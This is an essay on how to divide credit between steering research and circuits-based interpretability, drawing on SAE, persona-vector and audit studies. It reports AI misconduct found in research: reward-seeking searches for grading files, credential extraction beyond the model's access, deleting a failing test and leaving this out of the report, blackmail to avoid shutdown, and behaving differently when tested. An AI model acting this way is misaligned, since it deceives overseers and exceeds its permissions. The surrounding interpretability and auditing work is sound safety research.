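Changing the meaning of "mechanistic" can change who appears to have invented something. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's list of milestones in mechanistic interpretability puts Vig and colleagues' 2020 application of causal mediation analysis to GPT-2 under "circuit discovery". The classification is reasonable in the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic", because Vig's team measured the causal effects of neurons and attention heads. But a reader who takes the list as a history of the community that grew out of the Circuits thread will wrongly conclude that this community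 introduced patching to language models.

The argument that steering rests on circuits research can go wrong in the same way. Its second premise is that an idea came from circuits research. Replacing "circuits research" with "mechanistic interpretability" in the broad technical sense makes the premise true of almost any idea about a network's internals, including probes and the earliest steering vectors. But steering would then be part of mechanistic interpretability, not a separate field that rests on it. The strict definition is too narrow, because it would deny circuits researchers credit for ideas in papers that don't give complete explanations.

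Tracing who took ideas from whom requires a historical classification. For the years before 2023, the authors' community is the most useful of these criteria, despite its faults, because it at least indicates whom they talked to and what they had probably read.

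## Studies that combine steering with feature and circuit analysis

By 2024 many teams were using tools from both lines of research in the same study. Asking whether a result would have held up without a particular tool is more informative than crediting the whole result to one side, as a comparison of track records requires. Some papers report an ablation, which repeats the experiment with one ingredient removed, or a baseline, which tries a simpler method. For others, the best evidence is that a different team reached the same result another way.

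### Steering with learned features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. To check what a feature did, the team held it at a chosen value while the model ran. The model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was held at ten times its highest normal value. Another feature was active on mistakes in code. Raising it made the model predict an error message for correct code. Setting it to a strongly negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the mistake.

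The directions in this study came from circuits research. The test came from steering, since holding a feature at a fixed value is a form of activation addition. The claim from circuits research that the model uses these features depended on steering, because without the test the team would have known only which texts activate each feature.

The bridge result probably didn't require an SAE, since AxBench suggests that a difference in means computed from prompts about the bridge would have steered the model at least as well. The SAE's main contribution was its long list of directions.

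Recent work suggests that such a list may be available without an SAE. Each neuron in the feed-forward part of a layer multiplies a fixed vector w by the neuron's own activation and adds the result to the residual stream:

x(new) = x + a(x)w

This is activation addition with a strength a(x) that depends on the input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". They chose neurons in open models by looking at the texts that activate each neuron and at what that neuron contributes to the output. Steering with these neurons' vectors worked about as well as trained methods. If the result holds widely, steering can work without SAEs, but it would still use the units that circuits researchers studied in 2020.

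### Taking a steering vector apart

A steering vector made from two prompts contains every difference between them. An SAE might separate the useful part from the rest, but applying one directly to a steering vector causes a problem that Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) describe in *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* Suppose p and q are the directions of two features, a polite prompt produces 3p + q, and a rude one produces p + 4q. The steering vector is then

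v = (3p + q) − (p + 4q) = 2p − 3q

An SAE's feature activations can't be negative, so it can represent the 2p but not the −3q. Running the SAE on each prompt separately and then subtracting the activations avoids this.

In 2024, Conmy and Nanda tried to decompose two of the vectors that Turner's team had made for GPT-2 XL. They used SAEs with 131,072 features, of which about 60 were active at a time. On the last token of "Anger", the most active feature was clearly about anger and made up 16% of the total feature activity. Adding this feature alone gave a better trade-off between producing angry text and damaging the model's predictions than adding the full "Anger" minus "Calm" vector. The feature worked even though more than half of the SAE's features were never active.

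The wedding vector, which came from the prompts "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", was harder. When Conmy and Nanda kept only the features from the first prompt that they could interpret, the vector was clearly worse than the original. It improved a great deal when they also subtracted three to five features active only on the second prompt. They could not explain why those features mattered so much, so interpreting the vector's features was not enough to identify which ones made it work.

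Conmy and Nanda had more success with editing the original vector. Using the SAE, they found that some of its features represented the spaces that Turner's team had used as padding. Removing these features gave a better trade-off and got rid of the double spaces in the model's text. The SAE may not have been necessary, however. A reader pointed out that averaging over many pairs of prompts, as in contrastive activation addition, should cancel such accidental features. Conmy and Nanda compared their method with vectors made from a single pair, so their results don't show that an SAE improves on a carefully made difference in means.

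*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes a similar attempt on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers derived a steering vector from multiple-choice questions with sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. For Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, they rebuilt the vector from three SAE features. The first was active on answers, including some wrong ones. The second may have been active on repeated phrases, and the third was active after the model had picked an option in a multiple-choice question. The rebuilt vector steered less effectively than the original, but it did not produce gibberish at high strength. For two of Google's Gemma models, the researchers found no small set of features that reproduced the steering.

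The features they did find suggest that the vector partly represents the format of the questions, which is a useful warning for anyone who plans to use the vector in ordinary conversation. But the vector already worked, and they used the SAE only to describe it.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains an SAE on a large collection of steering vectors instead of on ordinary activations. To make these vectors, the researchers collect activations at each token of positive and negative texts, pair each activation with its nearest neighbour in the other set, and subtract one from the other. After training the SAE, they steer with each direction it has learned to find out what that direction represents. The method needs both the contrast between texts, which supplies the training data, and the SAE, which splits a broad contrast into more specific directions.

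### Personality traits

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts from a trait the researcher names. Given a description of the trait, a language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, along with questions that should bring out the trait. The team runs the target model under both sets of instructions, averages its activations over each answer, and takes the difference in means between the two sets. The paper focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts), with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

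The team fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on data that encouraged these traits. The distance a model's activations moved along a trait's vector correlated closely with how strongly the model then showed that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. The researchers also limited these changes by adding the vector during fine-tuning. If the training data favours activations further along the evil direction, adding the vector supplies that shift, so training builds less of it into the weights. The researchers stop adding the vector after training. This method preserved more of the models' general ability than subtracting the vector after a model had already changed.

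This work uses SAEs only to describe the vectors. The team looked for SAE features that point in similar directions, and for the evil vector these included features for insults and deliberate cruelty. None of the main results needed that analysis. The paper still has close ties to the circuits research community. Its authors include Andy Arditi, who had worked under Nanda, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team.

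SAEs were more central to an OpenAI study of emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and measured how active each feature was before and after such fine-tuning. They then steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original model produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. In ordinary text, the feature is active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

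The first step is closely related to a difference in means. An SAE rebuilds an activation as Dz + c, so the change in the average rebuilt activation is

D × (average z after − average z before)

The SAE breaks down the overall shift from fine-tuning into contributions from individual features. Steering then shows which of these contributions affect behaviour, since many features could become more active without making the model's answers more harmful.

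Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied the same phenomenon without relying on an SAE in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless answers in an open model with 14 billion parameters. Adding this vector made the original model misbehave, and removing its direction greatly reduced misbehaviour, even in versions that the team had fine-tuned on other data. This suggests that controlling emergent misalignment doesn't require an SAE, although the two studies used different models, so it doesn't directly test OpenAI's method without one. Without an SAE, however, OpenAI would have lacked its clue to where the behaviour comes from, which was the feature's link to villains in ordinary text.

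### Circuits that explain or predict steering

A steering vector can affect the output only through the later parts of the model, so circuit analysis should be able to explain how it works. Attention heads are a good place to start. A head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier tokens and multiplies it by a fixed matrix M. If a researcher adds αv at every token, the head's output becomes

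M × (weighted average of x + αv) = M × (weighted average of x) + αMv

because the weights of the average sum to 1. This assumes that steering doesn't change where the head attends, and it ignores the rescaling before each layer. The extra term, αMv, depends only on the vector and the model's weights. For the politeness vector v = (3, 4), a head with the matrix

M = [ 4 −3 ; 0 0 ]

gives Mv = (12 − 12, 0) = (0, 0). This head passes on nothing from the steering vector, although it responds to many other inputs. A researcher can therefore use the weights to work out which heads are likely to transmit a vector, an approach that goes back to Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework.

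*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to refusal and finds that steering vectors obtained in different ways act through similar circuits, and that about 10% of the model's connections are enough to reproduce their effect. Similar circuits might also explain why Braun's different vectors for the same behaviour performed about equally well. The circuit analysis was essential to the explanation, but steering did not depend on it, because in both cases the vectors worked before anyone explained them.

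Circuit analysis would contribute more if it could predict which vectors will work. In Anthropic's May 2026 collection of preliminary results, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner tested whether it could, using features learned by a relative of the SAE. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

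To see why, they looked at which later features each one connects to. They measured the overlap between the direction that a feature adds to the residual stream and the direction that a later feature responds to, and gave more weight to pairs of features that are often active together. The feature that had no effect led mainly to features for hex codes, the strings that represent colours in web design. The other led to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model write "green". This suggested that the hex-code feature would matter when someone asks for the hex code for green. Suppressing it changed that answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

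They then tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one, using different amounts of information. The score for a group of n features is

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (n − 1)

which is 0 for a perfect guess and averages 0.5 for random guesses.

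| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Removing the circuit information from the full set raises the score from 0.355 to 0.446, most of the way back to the score for guessing. The connections were therefore needed for the improvement, but ten groups is a small sample, and even the best score is far from zero.

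Predicting the effects of steering is useful when there are too many candidates to try, as there would be with millions of SAE features. With only a few, it is easier to steer with each one and look at the output. Prediction could also help with rare behaviour that takes a lot of resources to test. The team had several features related to desperation and a scenario in which an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one feature led to later features for acting on desperation, as opposed to discussing it, and only that one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail. The team expects the method to work for any vector in the residual stream, but it tested only learned features, so the results don't show that the method can predict which differences in means will steer well.

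### Auditing models before release

For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic used SAE features alongside several kinds of contrastive vector, including persona vectors and "emotion vectors". It derived the emotion vectors from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel a particular emotion.

To monitor training, the team listed concepts such as deception and cheating, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find SAE features that matched them. It then flagged transcripts in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set. A program based on Claude sorted the results and removed cases in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception. In one of the remaining transcripts, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for, and eventually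 found, files that would reveal how its work would be scored.

This procedure uses the contrast between texts to select SAE features, which then serve as detectors. Anthropic doesn't report comparing them with detectors that use the differences in means directly, so it's unclear whether the SAE was necessary. In AxBench, the difference in means detected concepts slightly better than SAE features did.

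Another investigation looked at destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked the model to delete. The team cut off real transcripts just before such an action, then steered an earlier version of the model as it continued them. Vectors for being peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". Anthropic had not expected calm to increase destructive actions. It suggested that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones lead it to stop and think.

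The team also tried SAE features in these experiments, but the three groups with reliable effects all consisted of emotion or persona vectors. These are contrastive vectors, so the result did not depend on a learned dictionary or a circuit.

One of the card's more surprising findings did come from an SAE feature. In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to sign a code change and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. Subtracting the feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Adding it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model stopped and described the task as unsafe. In some other cases, adding a moderate amount of a similar feature increased the bad behaviour, and adding more reduced it.

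Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent both an action and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval triggers a circuit that can override the action. The evidence for that circuit is indirect, consisting of the steering results and a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 between the feature and vectors for emotions such as disgust. The card doesn't trace the circuit, so the circuit is a hypothesis about what the steering experiment revealed.

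The team also relied mainly on steering to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would. The team made three vectors from pairs of prompts, one for recognising a test, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when watched. It then subtracted each from the model's activations during safety tests. As a control, it steered with vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

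Subtracting the three vectors moderately increased misbehaviour. The largest effect was on the model's cooperation with misuse, and the effect on deception was small. The control vectors had weaker effects or none the team could distinguish from chance, so disruption from steering doesn't by itself explain the result. The experiment required steering but didn't use SAE features. Its main limitation is that the team ran it on an early version of the model.

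Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Reading the activations can't answer this, because it doesn't show what the model would have done without the awareness. Suppressing the awareness and repeating the test can give at least a rough answer.

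Some findings came from a tool that belongs to neither steering nor circuits research. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, aiming for the description to retain as much of the activation's content as possible. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls an earlier form of the describing model "non-mechanistic" and warns that it can invent details.

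In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to a possible grader at about 10% of the tokens, although the model never wrote about grading. The SAE showed that the model represented its action as breaking a rule, but no feature revealed that it was thinking about a grader. Anthropic suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. An audit that relied on the SAE would have missed the model's thoughts about a grader. But the team didn't test whether those thoughts caused the model to delete the file, and Cheema criticises the same omission.

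### What the laboratories say they rely on

The two laboratories most closely associated with mechanistic interpretability have both given up full explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change first. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that over the previous year they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In a companion post, the team argued that researchers can have a significant impact without a nearly complete understanding of a model. One use it proposed was investigating why a model had taken a harmful action.

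Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, presented the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the posts appeared. His first example of work that had influenced him, and of what his field should be doing, was a steering experiment from Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested, it misbehaved more often.

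Anthropic described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Demand for practical help had also grown, partly because Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less.

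These statements support part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism, since the researchers best placed to reach a full explanation no longer prioritize it. They don't show that the tools of circuits research were useless. Anthropic still used SAE features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview, and Goel and her co-authors used connections between features to choose what to steer. A laboratory's current priorities are also poor evidence about where steering came from, because a team can stop using an idea it once needed.

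Steering has not simply replaced circuits research at Anthropic either. Lindsey particularly emphasises tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, though he does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

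## Ways of dividing credit between the two lines

### The comparison of 2025

In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott compared the two lines by their results and advised funders on how to respond. Their article gives reasons to expect mechanistic interpretability to fail, then lists its disappointments so far.

The first reason is complexity. A neural network has a huge number of parts with weak, nonlinear connections between them, and scientists usually start studying such systems by looking at large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could follow either.

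They also argue that an explanation short enough to fit in a person's short-term memory must leave out much of what a leading model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If the explanation captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

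This is a good argument against expecting a paragraph to explain a whole model, but a weaker one against explanations of a single behaviour, which most circuits papers offer. It also counts against steering, because a steering vector of 5,000 numbers takes up about 10 kilobytes and the score along it reduces an activation to one number. Steering also misses unusual cases, and sometimes common ones, as Daniel Tan and colleagues showed.

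The article's list of disappointments has five entries.

| Technique | Objection |
|---|---|
| Pictures of what a neuron responds to | Many neurons respond to unrelated things, and typical pictures are hard to interpret |
| Saliency maps | The maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values |
| Sentences that most activate a neuron in BERT | The pattern vanished on a different dataset |
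| Circuit analysis of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters | Months of work gave a partial explanation, which did less well when the task's format changed slightly |
| SAEs | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent |

Hendrycks and Hiscott credit representation engineering with removing dangerous knowledge from models, making them answer more honestly and resist attacks better, and changing their values. They conclude that funders should scale down mechanistic interpretability and plan as though it will not succeed.

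At least one entry is in the wrong column. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also places them outside the field. It calls an analysis mechanistic if it deals with a model's internals and tests causal claims by intervening on them, for example by steering. By this definition, saliency maps do not belong on the list, and making a model more honest by steering it counts as a success for mechanistic interpretability.

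The two columns also use different standards. Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize the Chinchilla study because its findings weakened when the task changed. Barez and colleagues report the same weakness in steering vectors, which often work less well on tasks that differ somewhat from the ones they came from. The mechanistic column lists only failures, while the other lists only successes, mostly from work by Hendrycks and his collaborators. The list of successes doesn't mention that in Hendrycks's own 2023 paper, asking the larger model to rate each answer worked almost as well as the best steering method.

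The opening sentence of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article differs between the magazine's website and the newsletter. On the website, it says that DeepMind researchers had given SAEs a lower priority. In the newsletter, it says that DeepMind had given its work on mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, which makes one tool's poor results seem to apply to the whole field.

### Replies to the article

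In *SAE vs. RepE*, the forum poster who thought the two approaches could coexist cited encouraging results with learned features, including Golden Gate Claude and an Anthropic experiment on a model that had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers changed the model's answer by weakening the features for Texas and strengthening those for China.

A commenter was less impressed because the researchers had multiplied the China features by 8 and the Texas features by −2. If the features had represented the two places cleanly, multiplying the Texas features by 0 should have been enough to remove Texas. Multiplying by −2 goes further and may push the model away from "Austin". The commenter called the paper great but concluded that the method had not separated the concepts cleanly. They wanted more research that fixes the known faults of SAEs or compares them with strong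 baselines, and had little interest in more applications without a baseline.

Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that mechanistic research gets too much money, and they accept that some of it should continue. Showing that both lines are useful therefore doesn't rebut their argument.

Two readers of the newsletter questioned the contrast. One pointed out that representation engineering makes a large assumption of its own, that concepts lie along fixed directions. The other had studied a small Llama model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 features that the fine-tuning had introduced at one layer, 13 made almost no difference when the reader's team removed them, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But the team also found five groups of features that tended to be active together, and three of these groups had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature.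 The reader argued that SAEs had produced the kind of population-level finding the article recommends.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to the charge that the field is reductionist, pointing out that mechanisms exist at many levels. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as one step in a larger mechanism, then explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither explanation is more mechanistic than the other. This answers the argument from complexity well, because mechanistic researchers don't have to start with single neurons, but it doesn't address the list of disappointing results. It also makes the two columns harder to separate, because a direction spread over thousands of neurons could be part of a mechanism too.

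The most detailed defence of interpretability's record is *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from August 2025, by Christopher Potts, who had worked with Geiger on interchange interventions. It replies to sceptics of interpretability in general and doesn't mention Hendrycks. Potts lists cases in which analysis led to better models. The discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and causal abstraction improved steering.

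The steering example matters most here because a method for explaining networks led to a method for controlling them. But causal abstraction didn't originate in circuits research, so the example mainly supports interpretability as a whole. Potts also counts informal studies of how attention behaves as interpretability, a definition so broad that almost any improvement to a model has some interpretability behind it. Potts stretches the field to include its successes, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott do to include its failures.

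Potts concedes that he still has no success story to point to on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to analyse circuits or activations. Potts wrote this before Anthropic reported using SAE features and steering vectors to audit Claude Mythos Preview. That is a better example than any he had, though the audits combined tools from both lines.

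### Dates, labels and communities

A fairer comparison needs a rule for deciding which line to credit for a result. Turner's method of steering GPT-2 by activation addition is a useful test case because its history is unusually well documented.

Scientists traditionally give credit to whoever publishes first. Under this priority rule, someone who makes the same discovery a week later gets nothing. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way of distributing effort among research programmes. If a second success adds little benefit to society, rewarding only the first directs people's work efficiently.

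Under strict priority, Larsen's team gets the credit in activation addition for adding a difference in means to a latent vector, Subramani's team for steering a language model with one, and Turner's team for removing the optimisation step. Circuits research gets no credit, and representation engineering gets very little. But Strevens's condition doesn't hold well here, because Turner's version came after several earlier ones and still added a lot by being so quick to use.

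Publishing a discovery is also only part of establishing it. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* distinguishes disclosure, which has a definite date, from validation, in which other scientists decide whether the work is correct and worth developing. Validation can take much longer. Subramani's team disclosed its method in 2022, but a year later Zou and colleagues left it out of their related work. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2020) similarly criticise the priority rule, arguing that what it rewards depends on how news of a discovery spreads among scientists, which can put some of them at a disadvantage. Turner's post had an advantage over Subramani's paper because it appeared on a forum where many AI safety researchers would see it.

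The priority rule also undervalues checking existing work. *Novelty versus Replicability* argues that it systematically discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments. Some of the most informative papers on steering, such as AxBench and the later study that reran its SAE results, compare or rerun existing methods, so a rule that rewards only new methods would give them no credit.

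Dividing credit by the labels researchers give their own work avoids arguments about dates but gives odd results. Turner announced the maze project as mechanistic interpretability, so the cheese vector would count as a success for that field. A few months later, his paper on GPT-2 called the same operation activation engineering, so the credit would go to steering research instead, though he led both projects.

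Sorting papers by their authors' community was the best criterion for work before 2023, but it fails for current work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a shared agenda for the field. Its many co-authors include Nanda and several people from Anthropic, but also Geiger, who developed interchange interventions, David Bau, who worked on causal tracing, and Wattenberg, who helped invent concept activation vectors. If they all count as mechanistic researchers and the label applies to their earlier work too, then mechanistic interpretability gets credit for inventing interchange interventions and concept vectors because of whom these people worked with later.

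### Removing a contributor

Another approach is to ask what would have been lost without each contributor. If V is the total value produced, the credit that contributor A receives is

credit(A) = V(everyone) − V(everyone except A)

One way to put a number on premise 4 of the argument for shared credit is to give each contributor credit for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), an essay about dividing credit for charitable work, gives two examples of how this can go wrong. In the first, Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. The project would fail if either of them didn't give, so each gets credit for 15 units, and the credits add up to 30. In the second, Newton and Leibniz invent calculus independently. If either of them hadn't, the world would still have calculus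 from the other, so each gets zero credit.

Cases like that of Newton and Leibniz are common. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that thousands of scientific discoveries had been made independently more than once. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed about 150 in 1922. Merton thought discoveries become virtually inevitable once enough knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He noted that this idea, too, had been rediscovered repeatedly.

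Merton had gone further in 1961, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that the ones that happen only once need a special explanation, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished, and other scientists made them again without knowing of his work.

If Merton is right, removing any one contributor usually delays a discovery instead of preventing it. Credit then depends on the length of the delay. Suppose activation addition produces 4 units of benefit a year and would have arrived three months later without circuits research. Circuits research would then deserve credit for 1 unit, however many years people use the method.

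Of Merton's two conditions, circuits research might have contributed more to attention than to knowledge and tools. By 2022 Subramani's team had most of the knowledge and tools for activation addition, without help from circuits research. But circuits researchers had helped persuade people in AI safety that the inside of a network was worth studying, and Turner's team included or consulted several such people. That could well have led to the method sooner, though nobody can say how much sooner.

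### Shapley shares

Game theorists have a standard way to divide credit so that the shares add up to the total value. If contributors arrive one at a time, each gets credit for the increase in value when they arrive. A contributor's Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, is the average of that contributor's increase over every possible order of arrival.

Suppose a method is worth 10 and needs both steering research and the idea that concepts are directions, which could come from either circuits research or earlier representation research. There are six possible orders for these three lines of research.

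| Order of arrival | Steering | Circuits | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, circuits, earlier | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Steering, earlier, circuits | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Circuits, steering, earlier | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuits, earlier, steering | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier, steering, circuits | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier, circuits, steering | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Measuring credit by removal gives steering 10 and the other two nothing, because either can replace the other. That seems unfair, since the method needs one of them. Shapley shares give each of the two a small amount. Sempere gets the same proportions for an organisation with one vacancy and two equally good applicants.

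However, the shares depend on how one counts the contributors. The next table keeps the method's value at 10 but changes the grouping and, in the last row, the assumed history.

| Case | Credit by removal | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| Steering needs either circuits or earlier research | Steering 10, others 0 | Steering 6.67, circuits 1.67, earlier research 1.67 |
| Same history, with the two sources as one contributor | Steering 10, the sources 10 | Steering 5, the sources 5 |
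| Same history, with earlier research as three separate contributors | Steering 10, others 0 | Steering 8, circuits 0.5, the others 0.5 each |
| Steering needs circuits, and earlier research would not have been enough | Steering 10, circuits 10 | Steering 5, circuits 5 |

The first three rows describe the same events, but steering's Shapley share is 5, 6.67 or 8, depending on whether circuits research and earlier representation research count as one tradition, two or four. Counting word vectors, image models and probing as separate fields instead of one cuts the share of circuits research by more than two-thirds. Grouping also affects credit under removal, since two contributors that each get nothing when counted separately get 10 when counted as one.

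Sempere found the same effect in an example about vaccination in India. A charity that sent reminders got credit for 250,000 vaccinations when he counted the government as one contributor, but only about 45,000 when he divided the government into ten agencies.

Specialists don't agree on where circuits research ends, and people such as Wattenberg belong to more than one group. Anyone calculating the credit that circuits research deserves, with Shapley values or any other method, first has to decide where to draw the boundary and how to count these people. The result will depend on those decisions.

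The last row of the table illustrates double counting. If the method needed both steering and circuits research, defenders of each line could truthfully say that the method would not exist without their line, and so claim all 10 units. A funder who added up the two track records would then count 20 units of value where there were only 10.

Shapley shares prevent double counting, but they still require someone to judge what would have happened otherwise. Suppose there is a 90% chance that earlier research would have been enough, as in the first row, and a 10% chance that circuits research was indispensable, as in the last. The expected share for circuits research is then

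0.9 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.0

With even odds it would be 3.33. The disagreement over premise 4 has moved into the choice of probability.

The rule also ignores who came first. Earlier representation research had concept directions before circuits research did, but in the example both get 1.67. The priority rule would give that whole share to the older work. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets all four of these conditions: the shares must add up to the total, equivalent contributors must get equal shares, a contributor who never adds anything must get nothing, and the shares from two separate projects must add together. But a historian can reasonably refuse to treat an originator and a later rediscoverer as equivalent. *Shapley values an introductory example* acknowledges that no way of assigning credit is mathematically correct.

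### Past credit and future funding

Hendrycks and Hiscott use what mechanistic interpretability has achieved to judge how much money it should get, but these are separate questions. Suppose one line has earned 8 units of credit, though its best ideas are used up and another million dollars would add only 0.1. A younger line has earned 2, and another million would add 0.5. The younger line should get the next million, even if the credit for past work was divided fairly.

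For a single funding decision, removal is usually the better guide. In the invented example, circuits research gets a Shapley share of 1.67, although the method would have existed without it. A funder who already knew that earlier research was enough to produce the method would not have helped produce it by also funding circuits research. Removal therefore gives the right credit for that decision, which is zero, even though that seems unfair to the people who did the work.

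Removal can still mislead when several people decide separately. Sempere imagines twenty people who can each do a small project worth 10, or all work on a joint project worth 100 that fails if anyone leaves. By removal, each person gets credit for 100 in the joint project and only 10 alone, so they all join and produce 100 in total instead of 200. Sempere recommends that people maximise their Shapley shares, which are 5 in the joint project and 10 alone. They could also get the better result by comparing the two totals before anyone commits.

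Barez and colleagues apply the same reasoning to interpretability. They recommend that investors estimate how much safety mechanistic research would add, compared with other uses of the money, before investing heavily in it. One of their concerns is cost. Training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE used to trace circuits, can take thousands of GPU hours on a model with 9 billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger. This is a better argument for limiting such work than the disappointments on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list, some of which concern techniques that few people would now fund.

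A field that has produced little in ten years will probably not produce much in the next two unless something has changed. Potts replies that people once dismissed neural networks and number theory too. But he picked fields that eventually succeeded, and many more obscure fields have stayed obscure. His own allocation of effort is more persuasive. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, but he would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, when such tests stop working.

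When Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its change of direction in December 2025, it also argued that "on the margin" more people should work on specific safety problems. Someone can accept this and still want a few researchers to pursue full explanations. Nanda had already told 80,000 Hours that the field needs a portfolio of methods, and that he had become a convert to probes, which he called boring but effective. Probes are older than both lines, so a comparison of only those two leaves out one of the methods he most recommends.

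Credit and funding can't be separated completely, because researchers choose what to work on partly for the credit they expect. Strevens's explanation of the priority rule is based on this. If people who carry an idea from one field into another get no credit, fewer will do it. This is a reason to credit circuits researchers for passing on ideas such as patching, even though others had them first.

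### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Someone who only wants to know which methods work can test them individually and ignore which line they came from. AxBench does this for steering and detection, and Barez and colleagues list two other benchmarks, RAVEL and MIB, for testing whether a method has found representations that affect a model's behaviour. A method's score doesn't depend on who invented it or what they called it, so nobody has to draw a boundary between the two lines or guess what would have happened without the Distill articles.

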